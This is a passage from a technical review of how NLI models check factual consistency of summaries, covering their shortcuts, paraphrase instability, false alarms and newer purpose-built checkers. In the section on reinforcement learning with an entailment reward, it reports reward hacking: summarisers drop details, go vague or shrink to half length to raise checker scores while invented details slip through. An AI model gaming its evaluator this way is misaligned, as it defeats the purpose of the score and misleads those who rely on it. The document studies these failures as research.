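An NLI checker's error rates can differ between systems, partly because many of its mistakes follow patterns in its training data, and some systems' outputs fit those patterns better than others. Chen and Eger planted errors and found that NLI scores catch most changed names and numbers. The models do worse when a false sentence rearranges the source's words, and they reject good replies because of harmless remarks such as "I love pancakes". These weaknesses matter more when developers use the score to select outputs or train systems, because this also favors outputs that score high by mistake.

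### False sentences made of the source's words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models predict entailment for almost any hypothesis that reuses the words of its premise. They described three versions of this shortcut, each narrower than the one before. The last column of the table shows how many MultiNLI training examples each version labels correctly and how many it labels incorrectly.

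| The model accepts | Premise | False hypothesis | Right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence built from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 and 261 |
| Any unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 and 72 |
| Any complete phrase or clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 and 58 |

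The broadest version of the shortcut is right in 89% of the cases where it applies, so training does little to correct it. Even the 261 exceptions may not help much. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care", and a model can get these right by learning a second shortcut about negation.

To test for the shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The shortcuts give the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were almost always right on the first half. On the second half their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowdworkers were right on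 only 76% of a sample, so the pairs are hard for people too, but their accuracy was about the same on both halves.

Summarisation systems make this kind of error on their own. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) quotes an article saying that Prince George would soon be an older brother because the duchess was due to give birth. The generated summary says that Prince George "is due to give birth to her second child", and every word of it comes from the article.

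Another article reports that the home built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, opened for inspection a day after his death. One summary sentence incorrectly states that "the home was built for inspection". Five NLI models gave this sentence entailment probabilities of 96% to 99%. They gave a correct sentence about the same home 34%, 54%, 86%, 94% and 99%, and only BERT scored the correct sentence higher.

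Extra training data can weaken the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates, about 8% of the size of MultiNLI, and most of the models then did very well on HANS. But when they left some templates out of the training data, BERT sometimes learned a new shortcut. After training on passive sentences that didn't entail their hypotheses, it got 0% on passive sentences that did entail them.

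Newer methods have a similar problem. *UNMASK* (2026), which automatically searches for shortcuts and trains the model to depend on them less, raised BERT's average accuracy on misleading word-overlap pairs from 9.5% to 54.3%, which is still close to guessing. The standard deviation across training runs was 19 points, and accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about one point.

Larger language models can also learn the word-overlap shortcut. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Llama and Qwen models trained on a small part of MultiNLI correctly classified only 39.2% and 45.1% of the misleading HANS pairs. The paper's remedy raised these figures to 47.5% and 50.3%. Models trained on so little data are a poor guide to the best NLI models, though. The large NLI model in *TRUE* did well on PAWS, whose false paraphrases reuse the original's words,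 so it can't have relied mainly on overlap.

### Guessing the label without the premise

A model can also predict many labels correctly from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier without the premises. It got 67% of SNLI labels and about 53% of MultiNLI labels right, compared with 34% and 35% for always choosing the most common label.

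The clues come from the habits of the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses. To write an entailment, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For neutral sentences, they added a plausible detail, a reason or a purpose. For contradictions, they used words such as "nobody" and "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out most activities. The instructions may have encouraged these habits. In their example about two dogs, the entailment mentions "animals outdoors", and the neutral sentence has puppies running "to catch a stick".

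The length of a hypothesis is another clue to its label. In SNLI, 60% of the entailed hypotheses had seven words or fewer, while the median neutral hypothesis had nine. Workers probably produced many entailments by deleting words from the premise. The premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailments but in only 0.2% of the other pairs.

NLI models that receive the premise also seem to use these clues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into those that their classifier had guessed correctly and those that it hadn't. The best of three NLI models was right on 93.4% of the first group in SNLI and 72.7% of the second. In MultiNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. Some of the difference may arise because the examples that are easy to guess are also easier to judge for other reasons.

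The clues come from the hypothesis, which is the output in the forward direction and the source in the backward direction. In the forward direction, a short, general summary may score higher than it deserves, and a true sentence with "never" in it may score lower. In the backward direction, a source full of negations could lower the score of every rewrite, however complete. This should do little harm when an evaluator ranks rewrites of one source, because the clues are the same for all of them, but it can distort comparisons between sources or make a fixed threshold unfair.

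Other datasets have the same flaw. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study in which models given only the hypothesis did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets. Replacing the crowdworkers with a language model doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that BERT, trained only on SNLI hypotheses, correctly predicted 88% of labels in data written by GPT-4, compared with 72% in SNLI. This suggests that GPT-4's hypotheses contain patterns similar to those in the crowdworkers', but stronger.

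ANLI's writers had to fool a model, which should have made easy clues less useful. Nie and colleagues found that RoBERTa trained on ANLI hypotheses alone scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5% in the three rounds. With the premise, it scored 71.3%, 43.3% and 43.0%. The premise added about 20 points in the first round but less than 2 in each of the others. Nie and colleagues attribute the small gains to the difficulty of the test examples in those rounds.

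### Different verdicts for the same meaning

If two sentences mean the same thing, a premise that entails one should entail the other. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested this on pairs that an NLI model had classified correctly. A language model reworded each hypothesis five times, for example changing "Sweat built up upon his face" to "The sweat had built up on his face". They kept a rewording only if the same NLI model predicted that it and the original hypothesis entailed each other. Two annotators checked 100 rewordings and considered 99% equivalent to the originals.

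For 12.9% of the MultiNLI pairs, at least one of the five rewordings changed the model's label. For SNLI and ANLI, which the models weren't trained on, the average was 23.7%. The highest rate for any model and dataset was 57.5%. Larger models were slightly more stable on MultiNLI but hardly more stable on the other datasets. A compressed version of one model was clearly less stable than the original.

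A single rewording changes the label less often than these figures may suggest, because each pair was reworded five times. If the label changes at least once for 12.9% of pairs, the rate for a single rewording is between 2.6% and 12.9%. But when a system generates many versions of a sentence and keeps the one with the highest score, any one of them can turn a correct rejection into a pass.

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, offer a way to measure consistency separately from accuracy. They write several versions of each problem and calculate the probability that a model is right on both or wrong on both of two versions. If θ is the model's accuracy on the versions of one problem, this consistency is

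P = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²]

where E is the average over problems. Suppose a model is 80% accurate. If it gets every version right for 80% of problems and every version wrong for the rest, P is 1, and wording has no effect. If it gets 80% of the versions right for every problem, P is 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.68, and all its errors depend on wording.

Srikanth and colleagues used 7,782 paraphrases written by people and found no model with both high accuracy and high consistency. The task was to judge which explanation is more likely or whether new evidence strengthens a conclusion, so the results may not apply to ordinary entailment. Evaluators could use the same formula on reworded summaries. They could also average the score over several rewordings, but each one requires an extra model call and might change the meaning.

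### False alarms on opinions and small talk

Some mistakes arise because the evaluator wants something other than strict entailment. *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (Steen, Opitz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot whose source compares American pancakes to Scotch pancakes. The chatbot repeats the comparison and adds that it loves American pancakes. Annotators called the reply faithful because the added remark makes no claim about the source, but the source doesn't entail the remark.

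To see how often this happens, Steen and colleagues used the word "I" as a rough sign of a personal remark. In the Q² dialogue data, its presence had almost no correlation with the human labels (−0.03) but correlated negatively with the scores of *TRUE*'s large NLI model (−0.40) and of a smaller DeBERTa model (−0.32). Both models therefore gave replies lower scores for containing personal remarks.

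They made three changes to the DeBERTa model. First, they trained it further on ANLI examples with a phrase such as "I am not sure, but" or "I love that!" in front of the hypothesis, keeping the labels the same so the model would learn to ignore such phrases. Second, they replaced e with e − c. Third, they ran the model 15 times with different parts of the network switched off at random and averaged the results, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. The table gives AUCs multiplied by 100 on *TRUE*'s datasets.

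| Dataset | DeBERTa | With all three changes | *TRUE*'s NLI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialFact (dialogue) | 81.8 | 92.5 | 77.7 |
| Q² data (dialogue) | 79.8 | 89.4 | 72.7 |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 80.4 | 79.3 | 82.6 |
| Average of nine datasets | 79.8 | 83.2 | 81.5 |

On average, the improved model beat a model more than 30 times its size, though the larger one remained better on most of the summary datasets. On dialogue, the change to e − c helped the most. Used alone, it added 9.1 points on DialFact and 6.5 on the Q² data, compared with 3.3 and 4.2 for the extra phrases. About 2,700 faithful texts had an e near zero, and the model had labelled almost all of them neutral. Nearly everything it labelled a contradiction was unfaithful. Both groups score near 0 with e alone, but subtracting c moves the contradictions towards −1 while the neutral texts stay near 0.

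Treating a neutral reply more leniently than a contradiction helps in dialogue, but the same leniency can hide invented facts. On Maynez and colleagues' BBC summaries, where unsupported additions are common, e − c lowered the AUC by 0.8. Running the model 15 times also takes 15 times as much compute. The average was 82.7 without that step, so most users can probably skip it.

Results on BEGIN didn't improve because its human labels do correlate negatively with the word "I". Steen and colleagues traced this correlation to one of the two systems that wrote the dataset's replies. That system probably produced both more invented content and more statements about itself. On such data, a checker that penalises personal remarks can score better without detecting the invented content.

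### Picking the summary with the highest score

Falke and colleagues were the first to use NLI to choose among finished summaries. They scored each summary by finding every sentence's best match in the source and averaging the match scores, a rule that SummaC later adopted. They then chose the summary with the highest score.

Crowdworkers judged 1,000 summaries of 200 news articles, with five summaries per article, all generated by one system. For 107 of the articles, the five included both correct and incorrect summaries, so a correct choice was always possible. The table shows how often each method chose an incorrect one.

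| Method | Incorrect summaries chosen |
|---|---|
| The system's own first choice | 42.1% |
| Random choice | 50.7% |
| DA | 51.4% |
| SSE | 45.8% |
| ESIM | 39.3% |
| InferSent | 38.3% |
| BERT | 28.0% |

BERT replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one 25 times and did the reverse 10 times. Selecting summaries with the older DA model gave worse results than keeping the system's own choices, even though DA had 86.4% accuracy on SNLI, so good results on sentence pairs don't guarantee good choices between summaries.

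Falke and colleagues then ran a harder and more realistic test, using ESIM to choose among 100 candidate summaries for each of 100 new articles. They used ESIM because their BERT model wasn't ready at the time. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, with 11 summaries improved and 14 made worse. A difference of three could easily be due to chance, but the small gain from the first experiment did not reappear.

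A larger pool of candidates may be part of the reason. Suppose a checker gives a very high score to 2% of false summaries, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of five false candidates gets such a score is about 10%. With 100 false candidates, the chance is about 87%. A false summary with such a score will probably be selected over a correct one with an ordinary score. Real candidates resemble each other, so their scores aren't independent, but a larger pool still gives the checker more chances to be wrong.

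In a third experiment, each NLI model compared one correct and one incorrect sentence with the same source sentence, for 373 pairs. Using single sentences avoided the problems of long documents and of averaging. ESIM, the best model, preferred the incorrect sentence in 32.4% of cases, about twice the 16.1% rate for people. BERT did so in 35.9%.

These models are old, and Maynez and colleagues later got a modest gain from choosing summaries with a BERT model.

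### What a forward-only reward encourages

Developers can also train a system to produce outputs with high scores. If the score is the forward entailment probability, even a perfect NLI model will reward copying from the source, leaving out details, and replacing precise words with vague ones, such as "40 patients a week" with "some patients".

The shortcuts in real models have the same effect. Short hypotheses with general words resemble SNLI's entailments, and copied words trigger the overlap shortcut. That shortcut also raises the score of an output that misuses the source's words, as in the home "built for inspection".

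### Training with entailment as the reward

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used an NLI score to train a summariser. They began with a T5 model that had learned to summarise BBC articles by imitating journalists' summaries. The model wrote new summaries, *TRUE*'s NLI model scored each finished one with the article as premise, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring summaries more likely.

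To stop the model from drifting into useless summaries, they added a penalty for moving away from the original model. The reward for a whole summary is

R = (1 − α) ln e + α Σₜ ln(p₀(t) / p(t))

where p(t) is the probability that the model being trained gives to each token t, p₀(t) is the probability that the original model gives to it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 increases ln e by 0.59. With α = 0.1, this is worth 0.53 after weighting, while doubling the probability of one token costs 0.07. The model therefore gains even if it has to double the probability of seven tokens. With α = 0.2, it gains only if it has to double three or fewer.

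The table compares both settings with ordinary training and with a simpler remedy, which removes the 40% of training summaries that the NLI model doesn't classify as entailed. People judged 100 summaries from each model, and the other figures cover the whole test set.

| Training | Entailed, by NLI | Supported, by people | ROUGE-1 | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 27.3% | 45.3 | 21.7 |
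| Filtered summaries | 74.5% | 31.3% | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 44.8 | 20.1 |
| Reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 41.8 | 17.7 |

The human ratings show that the improvement is real. With the weaker penalty, the share of supported summaries doubled, although the summaries became 18% shorter. Raters also more often said that the summaries contained the important points (78.0%, up from 61.6%) and were concise (61.0%, up from 35.0%). The fall in ROUGE matters little, because people found only 23.6% of the journalists' own summaries supported by the articles.

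Copying increased only slightly. The share of summary words that also appear in the article rose from 68.9% to 75.0%, and a measure similar to the average length of copied passages rose from 0.79 to 0.98. The model mostly used more of the article's vocabulary without copying whole phrases.

The model did learn to say less. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training with the stronger penalty, nearly always from not entailed to entailed. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, such as the fact that two people's arrests were on suspicion of manslaughter. In 13, it had used a broader description, such as saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Both changes make a summary less likely to contain an error, but also less informative.

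When Roit and colleagues trained a small version of T5, with 220 million parameters, its summaries shrank to half the length of the journalists'. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. With the same settings, the larger models changed their length only slightly, so the penalty is not enough by itself. The models that worked best had 11 billion parameters, as did the NLI model that scored them.

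Training also made the score less useful as a check, because it removed errors that the score could detect and left many of the others. Before training, people found 72.7% of the summaries unsupported and the NLI model rejected 36.1%, so it could have caught at most about half of the bad ones. After training, people found 43.4% unsupported but the NLI model rejected only 5.3%, so it could have caught at most one bad summary in eight. The two sets of figures come from different samples, and the raters had instructions to reject a summary for any slight fault, but these factors are unlikely to explain such a large change.

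The remaining errors fit this explanation. By majority vote, raters rejected 39 of 100 summaries from the best model, and 28 of those contained a small invented detail such as a name, number or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The NLI model had accepted most of these summaries. Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied on world knowledge, as SNLI's annotators did when choosing labels.

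Anyone who trains with an entailment reward therefore needs another measure to judge the result. Roit and colleagues also report Q², which rose from 41.1 to 54.8. But Q² also relies partly on an NLI model and may miss some of the same errors, so human ratings are a safer test. The paper's comparison with a system trained on human preferences has the same weakness, because it uses only NLI, Q² and ROUGE scores.

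### Checking a sentence before it is finished

*PrefixNLI* checks entailment while a summary is being written, because a reward given at the end doesn't identify which word was wrong. Language models write one token at a time, so the method checks the unfinished text with each likely next token added. Unfinished text counts as entailed if at least one sensible completion would be entailed. For an article about a former goalkeeper called Nicky, "Former goalkeeper Nicky" passes, while "Former goalkeeper Jeremy" fails as soon as the wrong name is added.

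If the entailment probability p of a continuation is below 0.5, the method changes the raw score ℓ that the language model gives to that token:

ℓ ← ℓ + λ ln(p / (1 − p))

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1 and p = 0.1, the method subtracts 2.2, which divides the token's odds against any unpenalised alternative by nine. With p = 0.4, it subtracts only 0.4. It does not penalise tokens with p above 0.5, so the output of an already faithful system should change little.

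The checker is a Llama model with a billion parameters, trained on unfinished summaries labeled with the help of GPT-4. The table shows the share of summary sentences that a separate, larger checker classified as supported, and the time per summary for the BBC articles.

| Size of the writing model | BBC articles | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Seconds, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 66.7% → 74.8% | 71.7% → 79.2% | 1.7 → 4.8 |
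| 3 billion | 76.2% → 82.4% | 80.1% → 85.8% | 3.1 → 5.4 |
| 8 billion | 81.5% → 87.0% | 87.9% → 90.8% | 5.3 → 7.2 |

The 3-billion model with the check did slightly better on BBC articles than the 8-billion model without it, in about the same time and with half the memory. On the other articles it was still two points behind. An earlier method completes the whole summary for every candidate token and then checks the completed summary. It took 114 seconds per BBC summary with the smallest model and improved faithfulness less, partly because it can penalise a good token for a mistake later in the completion.

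ROUGE and a measure of fluency changed little, so the gains probably don't come from empty summaries. But all the faithfulness figures come from automatic checkers, and the paper reports no human ratings of the summaries. The entailment check is also unreliable on unfinished text. On prefixes of real summaries, its F1 for detecting unsupported content was 47.6, though a checker trained on complete statements scored lower, at 33.3.

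The method needs access to the scores of individual tokens, which many commercial models don't provide. It increases writing time by a factor of 1.4 to 2.9, and the paper tests it only on English news.

### Deleting claims until the rest is safe

An evaluator can also delete doubtful claims after the text is written. Conformal filtering splits each answer into claims, scores them, and keeps those above a threshold. It offers a statistical guarantee that, for at least a chosen share of answers, every remaining claim is true. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this guarantee on answers written from reference texts.

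The method sets the threshold using answers whose claims have already been labelled true or false. Suppose one answer has a true claim with a score of 0.95, a false one with 0.80 and a true one with 0.60. The lowest threshold that leaves only true claims is 0.80, which also deletes the true claim at 0.60. The method finds this value for each of n labelled answers, sorts the values from low to high, and takes the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the share of answers allowed to fail and the brackets round up. With 50 answers and α = 0.1, it takes the 46th value.

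If an NLI model gives a false claim a score of 0.99, that answer needs a threshold of 0.99. With a target of 98%, the method takes the highest of the 50 values, so one confident mistake could make it delete nearly everything from future answers.

Chen and colleagues compared three entailment scores. One runs an NLI model on the claim and the whole reference text. The other two compare the claim with each sentence of the reference. The conservative version rejects a claim if any sentence contradicts it, and otherwise accepts it only if at least one sentence entails it. The averaging version takes the mean over all sentences that aren't neutral.

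On biographies checked against Wikipedia, the whole-document score matched or beat the confidence scores that large language models gave when prompted, and it was the most consistent of the three. This doesn't show whether scoring whole documents or sentences is better, because the whole-document model was trained on DocNLI's long premises and the sentence model on MultiNLI. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that an NLI model with suitable training may not need the document to be split.

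Chen and colleagues report that prompting a language model takes over 100 times as much computation as entailment scoring. For a single call, they estimate about 29 times as much for gpt-oss-20b and 67 times as much for Qwen3-8B, so the figure of 100 may count repeated calls. The saving is substantial either way, since the method has to score every claim in every answer.

All the scoring methods lost many true claims when the target was strict. Some answers ended up empty, which is the extreme case of how scoring in the forward direction favors outputs that say less. The usual measure counts an empty answer as a success because it contains no false claims, so Chen and colleagues also report how many answers keep at least one claim and how many still contain enough information to answer the question.

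The guarantee holds only if new answers resemble the labelled ones. When Chen and colleagues set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the labelled answers brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. A developer would also have to know roughly how common such false claims will be.

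### Penalising copied words

A penalty for word overlap discourages copying. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) use one in *From Articles to Premises* to evaluate rewrites of sentences from fact-checking articles. Each rewrite should make sense outside its article, so "The rate doubled in 2016" might become "The unemployment rate doubled in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics".

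A good rewrite of this kind adds context, so the original sentence won't entail it. Sahitaj and colleagues therefore test whether the rewrite entails the original. They call this the forward direction, but it has the generated text as premise, which makes it the backward direction in the usual terms. Copying the original would get a perfect score, so they multiply the entailment probability E by a penalty:

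score = E × (1 − O)

O is the share of the rewrite's words that also occur in the original. The rewrite about unemployment has 13 words, five of them from the original, so O is 0.38. If E is 0.95, the score is 0.58. An exact copy has an O of 1 and scores 0.

The penalty changes the ranking of the models that wrote the rewrites. Qwen3-14B had the highest average entailment, 0.91, but a score of only 0.03, because it mostly made tiny edits. Llama 3.3 70B had a lower entailment of 0.67 but the highest score, 0.21, and its rewrites were also easier to find in a search for evidence. Sahitaj and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful copy scores close to 0 even when the original sentence already makes sense alone and needs no changes.

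The formula also has a more serious weakness as a target for selection or training. The backward direction doesn't detect additions, and the penalty rewards new words whether or not the information they add is true. If the article is about unemployment, the rewrite "The divorce rate doubled in 2016, according to a leaked Vatican report" still entails the original sentence and scores about as high as the correct rewrite. Two annotators found no factual inconsistencies in a sample of 200 statements by Qwen3-235B, but the score wouldn't have revealed invented details if there had been any. A forward check against the whole article could catch them, but it would require another model call for each rewrite.

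## Have purpose-built checkers and large language models replaced general NLI models?

Purpose-built checkers and large language models have mostly replaced general NLI models for checking claims against long sources. In a 2024 comparison on human-labelled claims, a checker trained for the task beat a general NLI model of the same size by 13 percentage points and cost no more to run. Large language models do about as well as the best trained checkers on that benchmark and better on harder ones, but each check costs far more. Most of the replacements still take the source as premise and the output as hypothesis, and many train partly on ANLI, an NLI dataset.

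### Corrupting sentences from the source

General NLI datasets mostly pair short texts, and their human-written hypotheses don't contain the mistakes that summarisation systems make. Kryściński and colleagues tried to fix both problems with FactCC, a BERT model trained on whole news articles paired with single sentences.

A program picks a sentence from an article and either leaves it unchanged or paraphrases it by translating it into another language and back. Both versions count as supported. To create unsupported versions, the program swaps a name, number or pronoun, or adds or removes a "not". For example, a sentence saying that snow was forecast for Atlanta becomes one saying that it "wasn't predicted". The program also repeats or deletes random words so that the model learns to tolerate clumsy output. This produced about a million examples without human labelling, each with the article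 as its premise.

On 503 hand-labelled summary sentences, FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 51.5% for BERT trained on MultiNLI and 52.1% for BERT trained on FEVER. The comparison put the MultiNLI and FEVER models at a disadvantage because Kryściński and colleagues had removed all neutral examples from those models' training data, which therefore contained no unsupported additions that weren't also contradictions. Glover and colleagues' VitaminC model later did better on the same collection, without any corrupted summaries in its training data.

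Rules can create only errors someone has thought of. Most of FactCC's remaining mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people spot easily but find hard to write as rules.

### Turning reading tests into long premises

In *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*, Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020) blamed the short premises in NLI data. They took longer premises from the passages in multiple-choice reading tests, and merged each question with one of its answers to form a hypothesis. The hypothesis is entailed only if the answer is right.

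Merging a question and its answer into one sentence can introduce errors. For a question about which building four captives were in, simple grammar rules produced "The four captives inside on Tuesday were CNN headquarters." A language model wrote a correct sentence for this question but dropped or invented information on others. Mishra and colleagues therefore kept the language model's sentence only if its length was between 0.8 and 1.2 times that of the question and answer together. Otherwise they used the rules or, if those failed, concatenated the question and answer.

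They trained RoBERTa on each dataset and tested it on the same summary sentences as FactCC.

| Training data | Average premise | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 22 words | 51.9% |
| CosmosQA | 75 words | 56.0% |
| DREAM | 110 words | 75.7% |
| MultiRC | 252 words | 82.0% |
| RACE | 271 words | 86.6% |

Accuracy rises with premise length, but the datasets also differ in other ways. RACE has about 88,000 training questions and DREAM only 6,000. CosmosQA questions require inferring things the passage leaves unsaid, which is poor training for judging whether a text strictly supports a claim. The MultiNLI model reached 69.9% when Mishra and colleagues split the articles into sentences, so about half of its disadvantage came from running it on unsplit articles.

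### Long hypotheses and fake summaries

A summary can have several sentences, but the hypotheses in most NLI datasets have only one. *DocNLI* (Yin, Radev and Xiong, 2021) uses longer premises and hypotheses. Its 942,314 training pairs come from ANLI, reading-comprehension data, and news articles with human-written summaries. An article entails its real summary but not a fake one, which software creates by replacing eight words, five names or a whole sentence in the real one. In one fake, the UK's Serious Fraud Office has launched an investigation that it had actually dropped. Yin and colleagues read 200 fakes and found none that was true to its article.

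Another flaw was that RoBERTa could often tell the fake summaries from real ones without the article, just as models can often guess SNLI labels from the hypothesis alone. Yin and colleagues therefore added two kinds of pairs, one in which a fake summary is entailed and one in which a real summary isn't. In the first kind, the premise is the fake summary plus one extra sentence. In the second, the premise is a fake summary and the hypothesis is the real summary it came from. Because the premise in these added pairs is itself a summary, DocNLI is an exception to the rule that the source stays the premise.

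### Training a model to write plausible errors

Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) designed *Falsesum* to produce errors that read more naturally than random replacements. Their software lists the events, people and things mentioned in an article and its human-written summary, then blanks out some phrases in the summary. A language model learns to fill the blanks from the list. To create false summaries, the researchers remove the correct phrases from the list, so the model has to use wrong ones. A summary about two judges who "plead guilty to federal fraud charges" became one in which "many of the children" face those charges. A code in the input controls whether the model misuses information from the article or invents something new. The article is always the premise.

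Some of the resulting labels are wrong. In a check of 200 summaries that were supposed to be false, about 14% of those meant to misuse the article and 19% of those meant to add something new were consistent with the article.

But Falsesum's errors are harder to spot from style alone. Given only the hypotheses, RoBERTa told true from false 69% of the time on Falsesum data, compared with 78% on DocNLI and 82% on FactCC. The DocNLI result suggests that the extra pairs didn't remove all of its stylistic clues.

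Utama and colleagues also found that a model trained on FactCC data tended to accept any summary that copied heavily from its article. This is probably because FactCC's supported examples are copied or lightly paraphrased sentences. The Falsesum model did better on these summaries.

### Labelling real summaries with a large model

In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) used real errors from summarisation systems. They trained T5 summarisation models of five sizes to get a range of errors, ran them on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and prompted FLAN-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, to label each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries inconsistent, but only 14% of the largest model's.

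The method produced about 1.4 million examples, again with the article as premise. An 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on these examples and ANLI reached an average AUC of 87.8 on *TRUE*'s five summary datasets, compared with 82.7 for the same model trained on ANLI alone. It also scored higher than its teacher, which reached 84.9 and is about 50 times larger. Gekhman and colleagues think the smaller model did better because it was trained on one task and on the right kind of text.

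Two studies make the methods easier to compare because they added equal amounts of data from each to a general NLI dataset. Utama and colleagues added 100,000 examples to MultiNLI and trained a small RoBERTa model, while Gekhman and colleagues added 100,000 to ANLI and trained the 11-billion-parameter T5. All the added summary data came from CNN and Daily Mail articles, so results on the BBC articles show whether the training carried over to new documents.

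| Added data | Utama: average on four summary benchmarks | Gekhman: AUC on CNN and Daily Mail | Gekhman: AUC on BBC articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| ANLI | 53.2 | Already included | Already included |
| DocNLI | 55.4 | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| FactCC | 69.0 | 84.2 | 81.3 |
| Falsesum | 74.2 | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| TrueTeacher | Not tested | 87.9 | 86.0 |

ANLI and DocNLI have longer premises than MultiNLI but helped the small model very little, which is further evidence that premise length isn't the main problem. Falsesum helped most in the first study, whose benchmarks mostly use CNN and Daily Mail articles. In the second study, it raised the AUC on such articles by 6.7 points but lowered it on BBC articles by 9.6, a loss that testing only on CNN and Daily Mail articles would have missed.

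TrueTeacher was the only method that helped on both, though its test on BBC articles was a little easier because its summarisers were trained on BBC summaries. Its training examples therefore had the same style as the test summaries, even though the articles were different.

### One function for many tasks

An NLI dataset covers only some of the ways two texts can agree or conflict, so Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AlignScore*, trained one model on 15 datasets from seven tasks, including NLI, fact-checking, question answering, paraphrase and summarisation. They define text b as aligned with text a if a contains all the information in b and b doesn't contradict a. This is forward entailment if a is the source.

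They kept each dataset's own kind of label. The same encoder feeds three small output layers, one for the usual three labels, one for yes or no, and one for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Training minimises the sum of the three losses. To score an output, they split the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the output into sentences. They then take each output sentence's highest alignment probability across the chunks and average these over the sentences. SummaC does the same with single source sentences instead of chunks.

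AlignScore uses the source as the premise when it scores an output, but some of its training data, such as paraphrase pairs, have labels that don't depend on the order of the sentences. If a shorter sentence leaves out a detail of a longer one, the pair may be labeled "not aligned" even though the longer sentence entails the shorter. The separate output layers may limit the effect of such labels, and the final score uses only the three-label layer.

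AlignScore has 355 million parameters and averaged an AUC of 88.6 on the SummaC benchmark, compared with 81.0 for SummaC's convolution version. Zha and colleagues report that it matched or beat measures based on GPT-4. It did less well against GPT-4 on a later benchmark.

### Claims that need several sentences of evidence

One test article for *MiniCheck* (2024) quotes two people on flight delays. The first says airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control. The second accepts this for weather but not for labour. A generated summary says airlines blame both but "experts disagree". This is half wrong because nobody disagreed about the weather. A checker has to combine both people's remarks to detect the error.

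General NLI data contain few such cases, so *MiniCheck* created them in two ways. In the first, GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined, then writes a document containing all these sentences. Removing one sentence of a pair usually leaves a document that no longer supports the claim. GPT-4 checks this before the example goes into the training data.

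The second way starts with a real document. GPT-4 summarises each third of it in a one-sentence claim, then labels whether the document still supports the claim's facts after one of the document's sentences is removed. The document is always the premise, and the same claim appears with documents that do and don't support it, so a model can't learn the label from the claim alone.

These methods produced only 14,000 examples. The best version of MiniCheck, which has 770 million parameters, was trained on these and another 21,000 from ANLI. It merges contradiction and neutral into a single "unsupported" label.

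### Asking a language model for a verdict

An evaluator can give a large language model the document and the claim and ask whether the document supports the claim, instead of training a checker. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, the model writes out its reasoning and then chooses "attributable", "not attributable" or "contradictory". The last two count as unsupported in the evaluation.

The wording of the prompt matters because a short instruction can't cover every borderline case. In the paper, adding nine worked examples, three for each label, improved nearly all the models. OpenAI's o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7 in macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims), the best result of any checker tested.

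The written reasoning is an advantage over a bare entailment score, but it can be convincing but wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* collected 344 cases in which a language model disagreed with the human label, but three other language-model judges all approved its reasoning. Human reviewers found that the model was wrong in 68 of these cases and that the label was wrong or debatable in the rest.

Smaller checkers can also help a reader find an error. Kryściński and colleagues trained a second version of FactCC that highlights the relevant passage in the article and the suspicious words in the claim. Crowdworkers who saw the highlights finished 21% faster, and their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low.

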